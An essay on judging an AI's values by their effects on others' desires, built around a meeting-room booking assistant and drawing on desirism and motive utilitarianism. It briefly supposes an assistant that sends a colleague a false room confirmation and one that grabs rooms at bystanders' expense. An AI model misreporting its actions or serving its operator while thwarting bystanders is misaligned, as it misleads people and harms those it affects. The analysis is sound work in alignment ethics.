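# Evaluating an AI's values by their effect on everyone else's goals

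## What is being judged: acts, dispositions and desires

AI systems now book, buy, write and negotiate on people's behalf, and their actions affect people who never asked for the help. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a system needs a way to tell whether its values are good. One proposal is that an AI's values are good to the extent that having them tends to fulfil the desires of others, and bad to the extent that it tends to thwart them.

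*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that manages a manager's calendar and keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. Nobody designed the assistant to get in the team's way, and it may have no information about the team's plans. The rest of the team are bystanders, people whom an AI affects although they are neither its users nor its operators.

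The criterion applies to an assistant's tendencies rather than its individual acts. Suppose that on Tuesday the assistant takes the last free room at two o'clock for the manager's call with a client. Whether that booking was wrong depends on who else needed a room at two, how much it mattered, and what the assistant could have found out. Whether the tendency behind the booking is a bad one depends on its effects over a year, in weeks when rooms are plentiful and in weeks when two of them are closed for repairs, and in every other office that runs the same software. A single Tuesday is poor evidence of those effects. The two judgments can differ, because a grasping assistant makes plenty of harmless bookings and a considerate one will sometimes take a room that somebody turns out to have needed badly.

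### Dispositions and values

A disposition is a standing tendency to act in certain ways across many circumstances. Researchers who test AI systems usually call it a propensity and distinguish it from a capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours a certain gender or age group when it hands out responsibilities. It could produce the best allocation but regularly doesn't. It would still pass a test that measured only its skill, on cases where age and gender played no part.

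Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have some evidence that an AI has dispositions, rather than just producing separate outputs. Tendencies that they estimated on one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) predicted how the same models behaved on tasks outside it. But the tendencies were modest ones, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, and the researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards them. It is therefore uncertain how well the method would work for anything as broad as a system's values.

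Under the criterion, an AI's values are the dispositions that determine which outcomes it tends to bring about, and which it gives up when it cannot have both. The manager's assistant therefore values the manager's convenience above the team's, whatever it writes about fairness when asked. Askell and Carlsmith use the word differently in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants its Claude models to have. They explain "good values" as genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them. That describes a motive, while the criterion measures results. The two presumably agree most of the time, since skilful care for people is a good way to help them get what they want. But if some form of care regularly got in people's way, an auditor using the criterion would have to mark it down.

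### Desires, goals and fulfilment

A desire is an attitude towards a state of affairs that moves its holder to bring that state about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists a similar theory as the most widely held, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Without the condition about belief, a woman with a stutter would count as desiring to stutter, because she is disposed to do it. A person can also have the disposition without acting on it, as when Janet wants a mango but doesn't go to the shop for one. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to things seeming good, or to the way rewards drive learning. The action-based theory has trouble explaining some desires, since people seem able to wish they had never been born, and no action could bring that about. But it is convenient because it leaves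 feelings out, so it can cover both people and AI systems.

Most desires are dormant most of the time. Someone who has wanted new skates for three months thinks of them only now and then, yet wants them throughout. Similarly, if a colleague needs a room on Thursday and the assistant books it on Monday night, the booking affects something she wants even though she is asleep. A desire also has to be specified before anyone can say what would fulfil it. If the assistant leaves free only a windowless room at six in the evening, the colleague can still get what she wanted if that was any room this week, but not if it was one with a screen at ten on Thursday.

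A goal is a state of affairs that someone is trying, or might try, to bring about. A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another, and a person can have one without acting on it. The colleague may prefer the sunny room to the dark one and never make it her goal to get it. Economists often reason from what people do to what they want, and back. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that a full set of goals determines an agent's actions, except when options tie, and that goals can be inferred from actions. They add that real people have conflicting values, so their behaviour may not fit any consistent ranking. An auditor should therefore be cautious about inferring desires directly from behaviour. For example, a colleague who no longer requests rooms may have lost interest in meetings, or may still want a room but have given up asking.

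Fulfilment means that the desired state of affairs comes true. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that the person need not know about it or feel anything. Satisfaction in the everyday sense is a feeling, and either can occur without the other. Suppose the colleague wants her candidate to get a job, and the panel says yes while she is on a plane with her phone off. Her desire has come true, but she feels exactly as she did before. Now suppose the assistant sends her a confirmation for a room that it has in fact given to the manager. She is content until ten on Thursday, though she never had the room. The false confirmation is the case to worry about with AI, because a system can produce reassuring text very easily, and doing so would improve its results in an audit that counted contented users.

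Heathwood discusses a theory of well-being on which a person's good consists in getting what she wants. The criterion requires only that fulfilling and thwarting other people's desires count when we judge a disposition, but it still faces some of the theory's puzzles. For example, a woman wants snow in the mountains purely for her ski trip, but she cancels the trip before it snows. She has got what she wanted and is no better off. The usual solution is to count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things wanted for their own sake. This seems roughly right for the office example, since the colleague wants the room only for the interview she will hold there, and counting both desires would count one loss twice. Heathwood is less sure that the solution always works. A father who sees straight As on his son's report card has plausibly gained something, even if he wanted the grades only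 as a means.

A man may crave cherry pie without knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. Many theorists would replace his actual desires with the ones he would have if he knew all the facts. Heathwood's simpler solution is to count his desire for pie along with the desires that eating it would frustrate, such as not being sick and going on a hike. This suits the criterion, under which those other desires already count. An assistant disposed to serve cherry pie to people with the allergy scores badly, and nobody has to guess what the man would want if he were fully informed.

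### How an AI can have goals

Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. That description is rarely useful for a rock but often useful for a walking robot. When the robot is sent for scrap, it is more useful to think of it as a piece of metal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn a similar idea, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, into a number. Their simplest case is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. They assume the mouse wants the cheese, predict how such a mouse would behave at various levels of competence, and measure how much better the best of these predictions does than a coin toss. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives it an 80 per cent chance of doing so, and scores on average 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about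 −0.50. A coin toss scores ln 0.5, about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 and one that wanders at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, though the researchers mention that a minus sign would fix this. The same method could be applied to the booking log, to measure how much better than chance the hypothesis "it is keeping a room free for the manager" predicts the assistant's next move.

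This evaluation does not depend on whether the AI is conscious. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-desire" to avoid assuming consciousness. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as desiring something. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) stresses that this leaves open whether the states are genuine, and that behaviour is an especially weak guide to experience in language models because developers train them to reproduce human conversation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of philosophical accounts, systems built around language models can have genuine beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, investigate internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Judging the meeting-room assistant does not require settling these questions, because the audit needs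 only the assistant's dispositions to act and the desires of the people in the office.

### Good for the operator, good for everyone

The manager, meanwhile, is delighted. Korinek and Balwit would say that the assistant has direct alignment, meaning that it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the harm to anyone else. (They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and we can treat the manager as the operator here.) Social alignment is consistency with the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone the system affects.

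Their best illustration is Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes them more politically polarised. In one version, Mark finds out and carries on, which makes this a failure of social alignment. In another, he is dismayed because he never wanted this, which makes it a failure of direct alignment. The software and the polarisation are the same in both versions, and only Mark's wishes differ. So we cannot tell whether a system is good for the people it affects from whether it is directly aligned.

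Economists call what the colleagues suffer an externality, a harm to people who neither agreed to it nor were compensated for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that orders supplies for a firm. The order changes a rival's revenue and, if the goods are safety-critical, the risks to workers, but neither the rival nor the workers had a say in letting the agent place orders. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among the AI, its user, its developer and society, in which an assistant can favour the user or the developer at society's expense. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) focuses on systems that advance the developer's interests at the user's expense. "Others" in the criterion covers all of these people. The manager's desires count too, and an assistant that refused to book any rooms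 would thwart them.

Social alignment differs slightly from the criterion. Korinek and Balwit define it by society's preferences, which often do not exist. Three people voting on three options can, as a group, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method of combining rankings avoids this kind of trouble unless it lets one person dictate. Korinek and Balwit therefore rely on the choices on which nearly everyone agrees. An auditor using the criterion can also judge cases where people disagree, by tallying the desires at stake, but has to find weights for them. The standard test of a desire's strength is which of two a person would act on if she could not have both. This test ranks the colleague's desires against one another but does not show how strong they are relative to the manager's.

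### The three steps of an audit

The criterion combines ideas from several literatures and is not an established auditing standard. Alonzo Fyfe's desirism holds that good desires are those that tend to fulfil other desires. Motive utilitarianism ranks patterns of motivation by the utility they produce. The preference-based ethics of writers such as John Harsanyi treats a person's own wants as the final test of her good. Technical work such as that of Yang and colleagues compares a trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same surroundings. Regulators also look at dispositions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists "model propensities" that include discriminatory bias, power-seeking and acting without reasonable regard to people's legally protected interests. But it treats them as possible sources of large-scale risk to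 be found and contained, and does not require anyone to add up whose desires a model fulfils and whose it thwarts.

Anyone who did want to audit by the criterion would have to identify the disposition, predict its effects, and count the goals affected.

An auditor can't identify the assistant's disposition from the booking log alone, because several dispositions could produce the same log. The assistant may simply book early, it may book whatever the manager could conceivably need, or it may put the manager's convenience ahead of any cost to anyone. These dispositions would lead to different responses if a colleague asked to swap rooms, so the auditor has to test that request.

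Predicting a disposition's effects requires a baseline, meaning what would have happened under a different disposition, and a realistic range of circumstances. An assistant's habit of grabbing rooms hurts nobody in a half-empty building. But if every manager in a crowded building has the same assistant, they will all book earlier and earlier, and people without an assistant will find no rooms left.

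Suppose the assistant holds ten slots a week and the manager uses six. Colleagues would have used two of the four empty rooms for meetings. The baseline is an assistant that books only once a meeting is confirmed, which would lose the manager a room about once a fortnight to a colleague who booked it first. Compared with that baseline, the grabbing habit gains the manager half a meeting a week, while colleagues lose two and a half. On these invented figures it is a bad disposition to have, unless one of the manager's meetings is worth more than five of theirs.

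## Desirism: good desires are those that tend to fulfil other desires

Judging values by their effect on other people's desires comes most directly from desirism, a theory Alonzo Fyfe has developed in about two thousand blog posts. He has changed his mind on some points and has not kept a definitive statement up to date, as a blogger found when trying to summarise the theory in *What Is Desirism?* (2011). Desirism was formerly called desire utilitarianism. In a comment on that summary, one of its defenders says the name was dropped because it was misleading, since desirism contains no utility to maximise. Marks (2016), in *Hard Atheism and the Ethics of Desire*, uses "desirism" for a different proposal, that people should give up morality and live by their rational desires.

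Fyfe (2016), in *Definition*, defines a good desire as one that tends to fulfil other desires, using "fulfil" in the same sense as the criterion. He adds that those other desires must be evaluated in the same way, and argues that the resulting circularity is harmless.

### Fyfe's premises

The theory starts from the claim that desires are the only reasons for action that exist. The Desirism Wiki rejects the usual alternatives, including divine commands, intrinsic values and categorical imperatives (commands of reason that bind people whatever they want). In *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts* (2012), Fyfe uses the example of Albert, who wants to be married to Kate and therefore has a reason to bring the marriage about. The marriage doesn't have to be valuable in itself for it to be a fact that Albert has this reason, just as it is a fact that the Earth orbits the sun at about 150 million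 kilometres. That distance is a relation between the two bodies, and a rogue planet could change it, but an astronomer can still be wrong about it.

In the comments on Fyfe's post, Eli Horowitz objects that this confuses what moves people with what they ought to do. His example is basketball, where a defender should not jump before his opponent does. Horowitz thinks this is good play whatever the defender wants, because it follows from how the game works. Fyfe replies that the timing of the jump matters only because somebody wants to win. If morality requires some further kind of "should", he says, then morality does not exist, and we can do nearly everything we use it for without it.

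The view that reasons depend on desires, which philosophers call Humean, has academic defenders, including Mark Schroeder in *Slaves of the Passions*. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a dilemma for him. If our reason to serve our desires itself depends on our desires, the view seems incoherent. If it does not, desires fail to explain at least one reason. Schroeder responds by making facts about desires part of the analysis of what a reason is. Heathwood takes the other side. He argues that pleasure and welfare can give us reasons, and that we can explain both in terms of desire, even if desires themselves never provide reasons in the relevant way. An auditor can therefore reject Fyfe's starting point and still count fulfilled desires as part of people's welfare.

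Fyfe then treats desires as tools. Someone who wants a car that costs $25,000 has a reason to get $25,000. Similarly, if Albert would benefit from other people having a certain desire, he has a reason to give it to them. Most of us don't want to be lied to, so we have a reason to want our neighbours to dislike lying, and they have the same reason to want us to dislike it. Fyfe thinks that nearly everybody has many strong reasons to promote aversions to lying, killing and breaking promises, and a desire to help people in trouble. He treats this as an empirical claim, which would be false if, for example, the followers of Ayn Rand were right that we should promote selfishness instead.

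According to the Desirism Wiki, every true value claim answers four questions: what we are evaluating, which desires are relevant, whether the thing satisfies those desires, and whether it does so directly or as a means. For the meeting-room assistant, we are evaluating its habit of reserving rooms early. The relevant desires are those of everybody in the office. The habit thwarts more of these desires than it fulfils, and it does so indirectly, because people want rooms and have no desires about the habit itself.

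Evaluating desires in this way is useful only if people can change them, and Fyfe claims that some desires are malleable. Praise and reward act on the brain's reward system and strengthen a desire, while condemnation and punishment strengthen an aversion. Scolding makes children less inclined to hit each other, but it cannot stop a person from being thirsty, so condemning thirst is useless. Moral words are also tools for changing desires, because calling someone a liar both describes and condemns him.

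An AI system's dispositions are malleable too, and in one respect more so than a person's, since developers can reward some outputs and penalise others many thousands of times in training. But fewer people can change them. Anyone on the team can tell off a colleague who lies to them, but if the assistant takes all the rooms, it will probably do the same next week despite the team's complaints unless somebody retrains or reconfigures it. Everyone in the office has a reason to promote better dispositions in the assistant, but only its developer, and to some extent the manager, can act on that reason.

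Fyfe defines the right act as the one that a person with good desires and no bad ones would do in the circumstances. In *Kmeson's 2nd Question* (2008) he applies this to a doctor who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Fyfe wants doctors to be people who could not bring themselves to do it. If we approved of the killing, we would be approving of a weaker aversion to killing in general, and many people would then kill because they had wrongly convinced themselves it was for the best.

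The desires that Fyfe recommends often refer to the person who has them. We have reason to promote the desire "that I keep my promises", which gives each person a motive to keep her own, rather than the desire "that promises be kept", which would have everyone policing everyone else. Similarly, an AI assistant with an aversion to its own lying will refuse to lie even to stop two other assistants from lying, while one with an aversion to lies in general might tell one lie to prevent two.

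Desirism also accounts for excuses, which Fyfe's *Why Should I Accept Desirism?* (2012) treats as claims that block the inference from a bad-looking act to a bad desire. If the assistant took the last room because a faulty calendar showed five more, we can infer little about its values from the booking. Fyfe points out that criminal courts already ask about the state of mind behind an act, and concludes that people have practised desirism for thousands of years without knowing the word.

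### Alph and Betty

Fyfe's clearest illustration is in *Desirism* (2012). Alph lives on a small planet and has only one desire, to gather stones. He spends his days putting them in a pile. He has no desire for the pile itself, so he is stuck once every stone is in it and there is nothing left to gather. A second creature, Betty, has no desires. Alph has two injections that he could give her. One would make her want to gather stones, and the other would make her want to scatter them.

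Alph's choice greatly affects how much he can gather, as some invented figures show. Suppose there are 100 loose stones and each creature can move ten a day. On his own, Alph can gather for ten days. If Betty gathers too, the stones run out in five days, and he has gathered only 50. If she scatters ten a day, he never runs out. If she scatters only six a day, the supply falls by four a day, so Alph can work at full speed for 25 days and then gather only the six she scatters each day.

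So Alph should give her the desire to scatter. It is a good desire for Betty to have because of what Alph wants, and for no other reason. If he had wanted to scatter stones, the desire to gather them would have been the better one to give her. The arrangement also suits Betty, once she has the desire, since his gathering keeps her supplied with stones to scatter. (Whether it is acceptable to give someone a desire for your own convenience is a separate question, which comes up later in connection with AI systems that change what people want.)

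Betty's desire can fulfil Alph's without her caring about him. Fyfe distinguishes desires *to* do something from desires *that* do something. A desire to fulfil Alph's desires would be about his desires, whereas Betty's desire is about stones and happens to fulfil his. Philosophers also write "a desire that P" to say what somebody wants, but here "desires that" means desires which have a certain effect. Fyfe recommends desires that fulfil other desires, and he thinks people can have them without thinking about fulfilment in general. For example, a father who wants his child to be healthy is thinking about the child.

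An AI's values could therefore pass the criterion without containing any concern for others. Suppose a different office assistant prefers a short list of bookings. It cancels each booking as soon as the manager no longer needs the room, so colleagues always find rooms free. The assistant has no information about the colleagues and would not use any if it did. Its preference is a good value by the criterion, but not in Askell and Carlsmith's sense, which includes genuine care.

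That might seem too generous, since an assistant that helps people by coincidence could stop helping them when something changes. Imagine that Alph gets bored with gathering stones and decides to build a wall. Every night Betty pulls it down. She hasn't changed, and she has no reason to stop. Fyfe even mentions that she would have a reason to protect Alph's desire to gather stones if it were in danger of dying out, so she might try to talk him out of the wall. Similarly, if the firm started locking any room that somebody had cancelled that day, to save on heating, the tidy assistant's habit would shut colleagues out of rooms they could otherwise have borrowed.

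A Betty who wanted to help Alph would notice the wall and leave it alone. But concern depends on getting the other person's desires right. Someone who watched Alph put stones on a pile all day would naturally conclude that he wanted a big pile. A caring Betty would then help him build it, and in five days he would have nothing to do, so a Betty who scattered the stones and was indifferent to him would have served him better. Concern is likely to be the safer value where desires and circumstances change often and the helper can find out about the changes. A simple habit with good effects may be safer where they hardly change, or where the helper is bad at reading people.

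The criterion can account for this because it covers a realistic range of circumstances. If offices often change their rules about rooms, a preference for short lists will score worse than it did in a single week of testing. In practice, it is hard to predict what the AI will do in untested circumstances. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers whether the good behaviour of current systems comes from a tangle of alien drives. It acknowledges that people would find it harder to predict how such drives apply in new cases, but offers some reassurance: current systems already behave well in situations unlike their training. If their drives are alien, this is evidence that such drives can carry over to new cases. An auditor therefore has reason to change the rules during the test and check whether the assistant still helps when helping conflicts with tidiness.

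### Why care about other people's desires?

Critics often ask Fyfe why they should care about the desires of others, and he answers, "Perhaps you shouldn't." He does not think that people need to want the fulfilment of desires in general, and even for those who do, it would be one interest among many. The critics wrongly assume that desirism puts fulfilment above everything else, as Bentham did with pleasure, and that Fyfe owes everyone an argument for doing so. Fyfe says that Betty could read everything he has written and rightly conclude that she has no reason to do anything but scatter stones.

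Some readers see this as an admission that the theory isn't about morality. One critic, quoted in Fyfe's *Prescriptions* (2010), complains that Fyfe has redefined "ought" to mean that other people have reasons to encourage certain desires, and that this is hardly a prescription. The objection has some force. If Sam enjoys lying and nobody can catch him, Fyfe can truthfully tell him that the rest of us have strong reasons to make him dislike it, and Sam can agree and go on lying. Fyfe would say that no moral theory can do better, and that this is why people use praise and punishment as well as argument.

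Richard Chappell, a philosopher who once held Fyfe's view, objects in *Open Thread* (2008) that desirism artificially separates values from beliefs. He argues that some combinations of the two are irrational, so having certain beliefs can rationally require a person to have certain desires. If he is right, perhaps Betty ought to care about Alph once she knows that he has desires too, and would be making a mistake if she didn't. Chappell allows that someone can make this kind of mistake and remain unmoved, so whether he or Fyfe is right, an auditor who wants to predict the assistant's behaviour has to find out what motivates it. The dispute matters more to anyone who hopes that an AI will reason its way to good values, since on Fyfe's view greater intelligence might only make Betty better at scattering stones.

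Chappell's less important objection is that evaluating everything by way of desires is arbitrary, because we could ask directly whether an act is right without asking which desires a good person would have. The objection counts against Fyfe's definition of a right act, but the criterion does not depend on that definition. We can use the criterion to evaluate an AI's values and use some other theory to evaluate single acts.

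### Weighing one desire against another

If a third creature on the planet wants the ground clear so that she can roll about on it, Betty's scattering fulfils Alph's desire but thwarts hers. To say whether Betty's desire to scatter is still good, we have to weigh one effect against the other, and Fyfe's critics complain that he never explains how. In a comment on *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts*, Matthew Fuller asks how anyone can calculate desires when few people know what they want or what would follow from getting it. Others have asked Fyfe for a mathematical version and not received one. Critics also complain that he relies on examples such as rape and child abuse, where everybody already knows the right answer and no weighing seems necessary.

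Fyfe replies to Fuller that a precise answer is unnecessary. Given a few dozen bank accounts, he says, he could estimate the total reasonably well by glancing at the largest amounts. This is a fair answer to a complaint about missing information. But the accounts all hold the same currency, or currencies that can be converted at a published rate. The harder problem is that there may be no exchange rate between Alph's desire to gather and his neighbour's desire to roll, and adding up only the largest amounts does not help if we cannot tell which are largest.

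Fyfe gives a different kind of answer in *Kmeson's 2nd Question*. A reader asks him to imagine a knob that greatly satisfies one person's desires at the expense of another person's lesser ones, and asks how far to turn it. Fyfe says that only a creature whose only desire was to fulfil desires would set the knob purely by which position fulfils the most. Anyone else will set it according to everything she cares about, and we have reason to want her to care about equality. He argues for this from diminishing returns. A person spends her first $100 on what she wants most and the next $100 on something she wants a little less, until another $100 is worth almost nothing to her. So the further we move from an equal split, the more likely it is that the loser loses more than the winner gains. Fyfe would therefore set the knob to give both people a fair amount, even if the total would have been higher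 at one end.

This is useful in the office, because we can say that the manager's seventh room of the week probably matters less to her than a colleague's only room matters to him, without measuring how strongly either of them feels. The comparison does assume that the two are sufficiently alike. Part of Fyfe's answer may not apply to AI. He sets aside the creature with a single desire because no human being is like that, but a developer could at least try to build a system whose only aim was to fulfil as many desires as possible. Fyfe would then have to rely on his argument about the doctor, that an agent willing to do anything for a good enough total will do terrible things when it miscalculates the total.

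Beyond this, Fyfe speaks of "the more and stronger" of our desires and gives no formula. Others face this problem too. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, assumes that we can compare the desires of different people and tries to explain what makes such comparisons true. He proposes that the facts that settle what somebody desires include how pleasant or unpleasant her experiences are. If he is right, the strengths of the manager's desire and her colleague's are real quantities that we could in principle compare, but an auditor would still have to find out how several dozen people feel about meeting rooms.

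Fyfe's rough approach works for lopsided cases but fails in close ones. An assistant that lied to everyone in the building to save the manager a minute would be judged bad under any plausible weights. The verdict against the grabbing assistant would change only if one of the manager's meetings were worth more than five of her colleagues', and most people in the office could say whether that is likely. If the ratio had been closer to one, they would have needed precise weights, which nobody has.

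### Applying desirism to machines

Luke Muehlhauser, who made a podcast about desirism with Fyfe, doubted that most of the theory has much to do with AI. When asked what it implied for "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI with goals that are good for people, he answered that desirism tries to explain particular human concepts, such as negligence, excuse and the guilty mind in criminal law. He thought its foundations might well have implications for AI, but that these could have little in common with most of what Fyfe writes about. He later thought desirism was a less clear way of talking about value than the one he was developing, though he still preferred it to many others.

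His doubt seems mostly right as far as the criterion is concerned. An auditor needs the idea that we can evaluate a desire by its effect on other desires, but can ignore most of Fyfe's account of apologies, excuses and blame. But the distinction between "desires to" and "desires that", which is probably the most useful part of the theory for an auditor, belongs to the foundations.

Fyfe applied desirism to machines in a 2012 blog post, *Machine Morality*. He begins by rejecting rules like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. Fyfe says that, from the robot's point of view, such rules lead to second-class citizenship. He instead imagines a community of machines, each of which assigns values to various propositions being true, predicts the results of its possible actions, and picks the action that makes the most highly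 valued propositions true. Each machine can also use the others' values and data to predict what they will do. Experience changes the machines' values. When an action leads to something a machine strongly disvalues, the machine comes to disvalue the situations that led up to it as well, much as an animal shocked in a doorway develops an aversion to similar doors.

Suppose that Machine 2 gives Machine 1 false data to get it to do something useful. Machine 1 has a reason to prevent this, since it needs accurate data to get what it values. So whenever it catches Machine 2 lying, it punishes it by bringing about something that Machine 2 disvalues. This deters Machine 2 and also gives it an aversion to lying itself, which could stop it from lying even when it would not be punished. Fyfe adds a rule that machines which observe the punishment acquire some of the same aversion. Since every machine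 has a reason to punish lies told to it, the aversion spreads through the community. Machines also begin to offer excuses, because a machine that faces punishment has a reason to show that its values did not cause the harm. Fyfe thought one could build up the rest of morality in the same way, and said he would like to see someone do it in a computer model.

The machines in this community don't have to start with any concern for one another, but the model does require that they depend on one another, that they can punish one another, and that punishment changes what they value. The meeting-room assistant meets none of these conditions with respect to the manager's colleagues. It needs nothing from them, they cannot punish it, and their annoyance does not change its values unless somebody feeds it back into training. A machine that could avoid all punishment would be in a similar position,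 however many people had reason to change it.

Neither Fyfe nor anyone else appears to have taken the idea further. The nearest recent work uses a different theory. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) draw on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's book *In Praise of Desire* to argue that some AI systems can be morally responsible for the harm they cause, in the sense that we can attribute their conduct to them. Their paper is about blame for harm already done. An auditor using the criterion wants to know whether the assistant's dispositions are good ones for it to have, and would want bad ones changed even if the assistant was not to blame for anything.

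## Why the best motives can lead to wrong acts

Fyfe defines the right act as the one a person with good desires would do, so on his theory good desires cannot lead to wrong acts. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Robert Merrihew Adams (1976) instead judged acts and motives separately, by the same standard, and argued that the best motives a person could have will sometimes lead her to act wrongly. If he is right, an AI's good values can also lead it to act wrongly.

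Adams's standard is utility, which for his purposes is human happiness. According to act utilitarianism, the right act is the available one that produces the most utility, and anything less is wrong. According to motive utilitarianism, one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. Adams uses "motives" to mean mainly wants and desires, insofar as they lead people to act. A morally perfect person would have the most useful desires that are causally possible for human beings, each at its most useful strength.

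Utilitarians have long denied that such a person would want only to maximise utility. *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives* quotes the jurist John Austin, who wrote in 1832 that no sound utilitarian ever thought "the lover should kiss his mistress with an eye to the common weal". Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, thought people would be happier if they limited how far they consciously aimed at happiness.

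Motives have effects besides the acts they produce, so ranking them by those acts alone leaves something out. Sidgwick noticed that people enjoy a kindness less when the giver feels no affection for them, even if the gift is the same. Adams's main example depends on an effect of this kind.

### Jack's day at Chartres

Jack loves art and is visiting Chartres cathedral for the first time. He planned to spend the morning there, but he is so excited that he stays all day, trying to see everything. As a result he will miss dinner, drive for several hours at night, which he hates, and have trouble finding somewhere to sleep. In the afternoon he studies the carvings on the choir screen. He doesn't enjoy them much and won't remember them well, and he would be happier on balance if he skipped them and left. He knows this, but he cares more about seeing the cathedral than about maximising utility,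 so he stays.

By act-utilitarian standards Jack is doing wrong. But if he had cared more about utility, he would probably have enjoyed the whole cathedral less. In *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Might'?*, Skidmore (2017) reports the numbers that Fred Feldman, a philosopher who replied to Adams, assigned to the example. A morning in the cathedral is worth 10 to Jack if he wants to see everything, and 5 if he wants to maximise utility. Leaving early in the afternoon is worth 2, and staying is worth −2. The enthusiast stays and gets 10 − 2 = 8. The maximiser leaves and gets 5 + 2 = 7. Enthusiasm is therefore the better motive by one point, even though it leads Jack to choose an act worth four points less.

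The total would be highest, at 12, if Jack enjoyed the morning as an enthusiast and then left on time. Adams thinks Jack couldn't love the cathedral just as much while caring even more about utility, because a strong concern to maximize utility tends to spoil people's enjoyment. A stronger desire for dinner and a hotel wouldn't help either, since it would distract him too.

An act utilitarian cannot justify the hour Jack spent at the choir screen by the pleasure of his morning, because his enthusiasm caused both. If he had somehow walked past the screen, he would have lost nothing.

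### Having good motives and trying to have them

Adams's second claim is that motive utilitarianism does not follow from act utilitarianism. An act utilitarian might say that her theory already covers motives, because we ought to do whatever has the most utility, and that includes cultivating useful motives. But motive utilitarianism concerns which motives we ought to have, not which ones we ought to try to have.

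In one thought experiment, Martha is completely dominated by the desire to maximise utility. She realises that she and her friends would be happier if she had some enthusiasms, so she tries to develop them, but fails. Mary has always had such enthusiasms without trying. An act utilitarian has no grounds to criticise Martha, because her acts are the best that were possible for her. But Mary's motives have done more good, which a motive utilitarian will count as a reason for saying that Mary has lived better.

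The distinction between trying to have good values and having them is easy to apply to AI, because developers try to give a system good values and the system has whatever values result. An auditor judging an assistant's values should ignore how hard its developers worked on them, although that effort matters when we judge the developers.

Adams also considers a Jack who was once a Martha and took "capriciousness training" to cure himself. Someone might argue that his lingering is part of a larger right action that began when he enrolled, just as we don't say that a man rightly jumped from a burning building but wrongly hit the ground. Adams replies that the man can't avoid the ground once he has jumped, but Jack can still leave the cathedral if he wants to, so staying is a new choice and we can ask whether it is right.

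### Can one person hold both theories?

Adams's third claim is that the two theories are incompatible as moral theories, though they do not logically contradict each other. People would be miserable if they worried about every small loss of utility, so the most useful conscience would mostly not trouble them about such losses. Someone who held both theories would therefore have to say that Jack ought to leave and that it is better for him not to care that he ought to. Adams doubts that an obligation people should take so lightly is a moral obligation at all.

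Conflicts over important matters are different. Perhaps the best kind of friend could not bring herself to sacrifice her friend's happiness, even when a serious duty required it. She would have reason to feel guilty if she failed in the duty, and to be ashamed of the motives she would need to perform it. Adams thinks a moral theory may have to allow for tragedies like this. He objects instead to calling Jack's afternoon wrong and then dismissing the wrong as unimportant.

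Adams prefers to solve this by changing the theory of acts. Under "conscience utilitarianism", we have a duty to do something if and only if the most useful kind of conscience we could have would demand it. Under this theory, Jack may linger as long as he likes. Shoplifting from a cheap store and telling inconsequential lies are still wrong, even when they do almost no harm, because a useful conscience would clearly oppose them. Adams leaves open whether such a conscience would also oppose a lie that did more good than the truth.

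Feldman (2012), in *On the consistency of act- and motive-utilitarianism*, argues that the two theories must be consistent if we formulate them correctly. As Skidmore explains it, Feldman considers all the ways a person could live from now on and ranks them by total utility. She ought to bring about whatever is true in all the best ones, whether it is an act, a motive or anything else. Suppose Jack can be an enthusiast all morning and change his motive at two o'clock. Then the life worth 12 is open to him, and he ought to change his motive and leave. If he can't, the best life open to him is worth 8, and staying is right because that is what he does in that life. Either way, his best motives and his best acts belong to the same life.

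Skidmore objects that this treats Jack as unable to leave merely because he doesn't want to. Skidmore has no interest in the films showing near him, so he won't go to see them, but he could. If people can do only what their present motives might lead them to do, then "ought" implies "might", and terrible acts stop being wrong. Skidmore adapts an example from Elinor Mason about Angela, who is so lazy and malevolent that trying to improve would only make things worse. She sees a toddler drowning in a wading pool and drives on. Her motives rule out a rescue and are the best she can have, so on Feldman's approach she did the right thing.

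*When a Free Act Costs a Motive* (McDougal 2022) offers a version of the reply that avoids this assumption. A mother is carrying her daughter, and her son wants to be picked up too. She could put the girl down and lift the boy, but the girl's tantrum would be worse than the boy's fussing, so she shouldn't. Similarly, Jack could leave, but he would need a different motive to do it, and he would lose more by changing motives than he would gain by leaving. This works only if the loss comes when he needs the new motive, and by two o'clock Jack has already had his good morning. McDougal therefore adds a companion who doesn't mind leaving early but would be upset by any sign that Jack was calculating.

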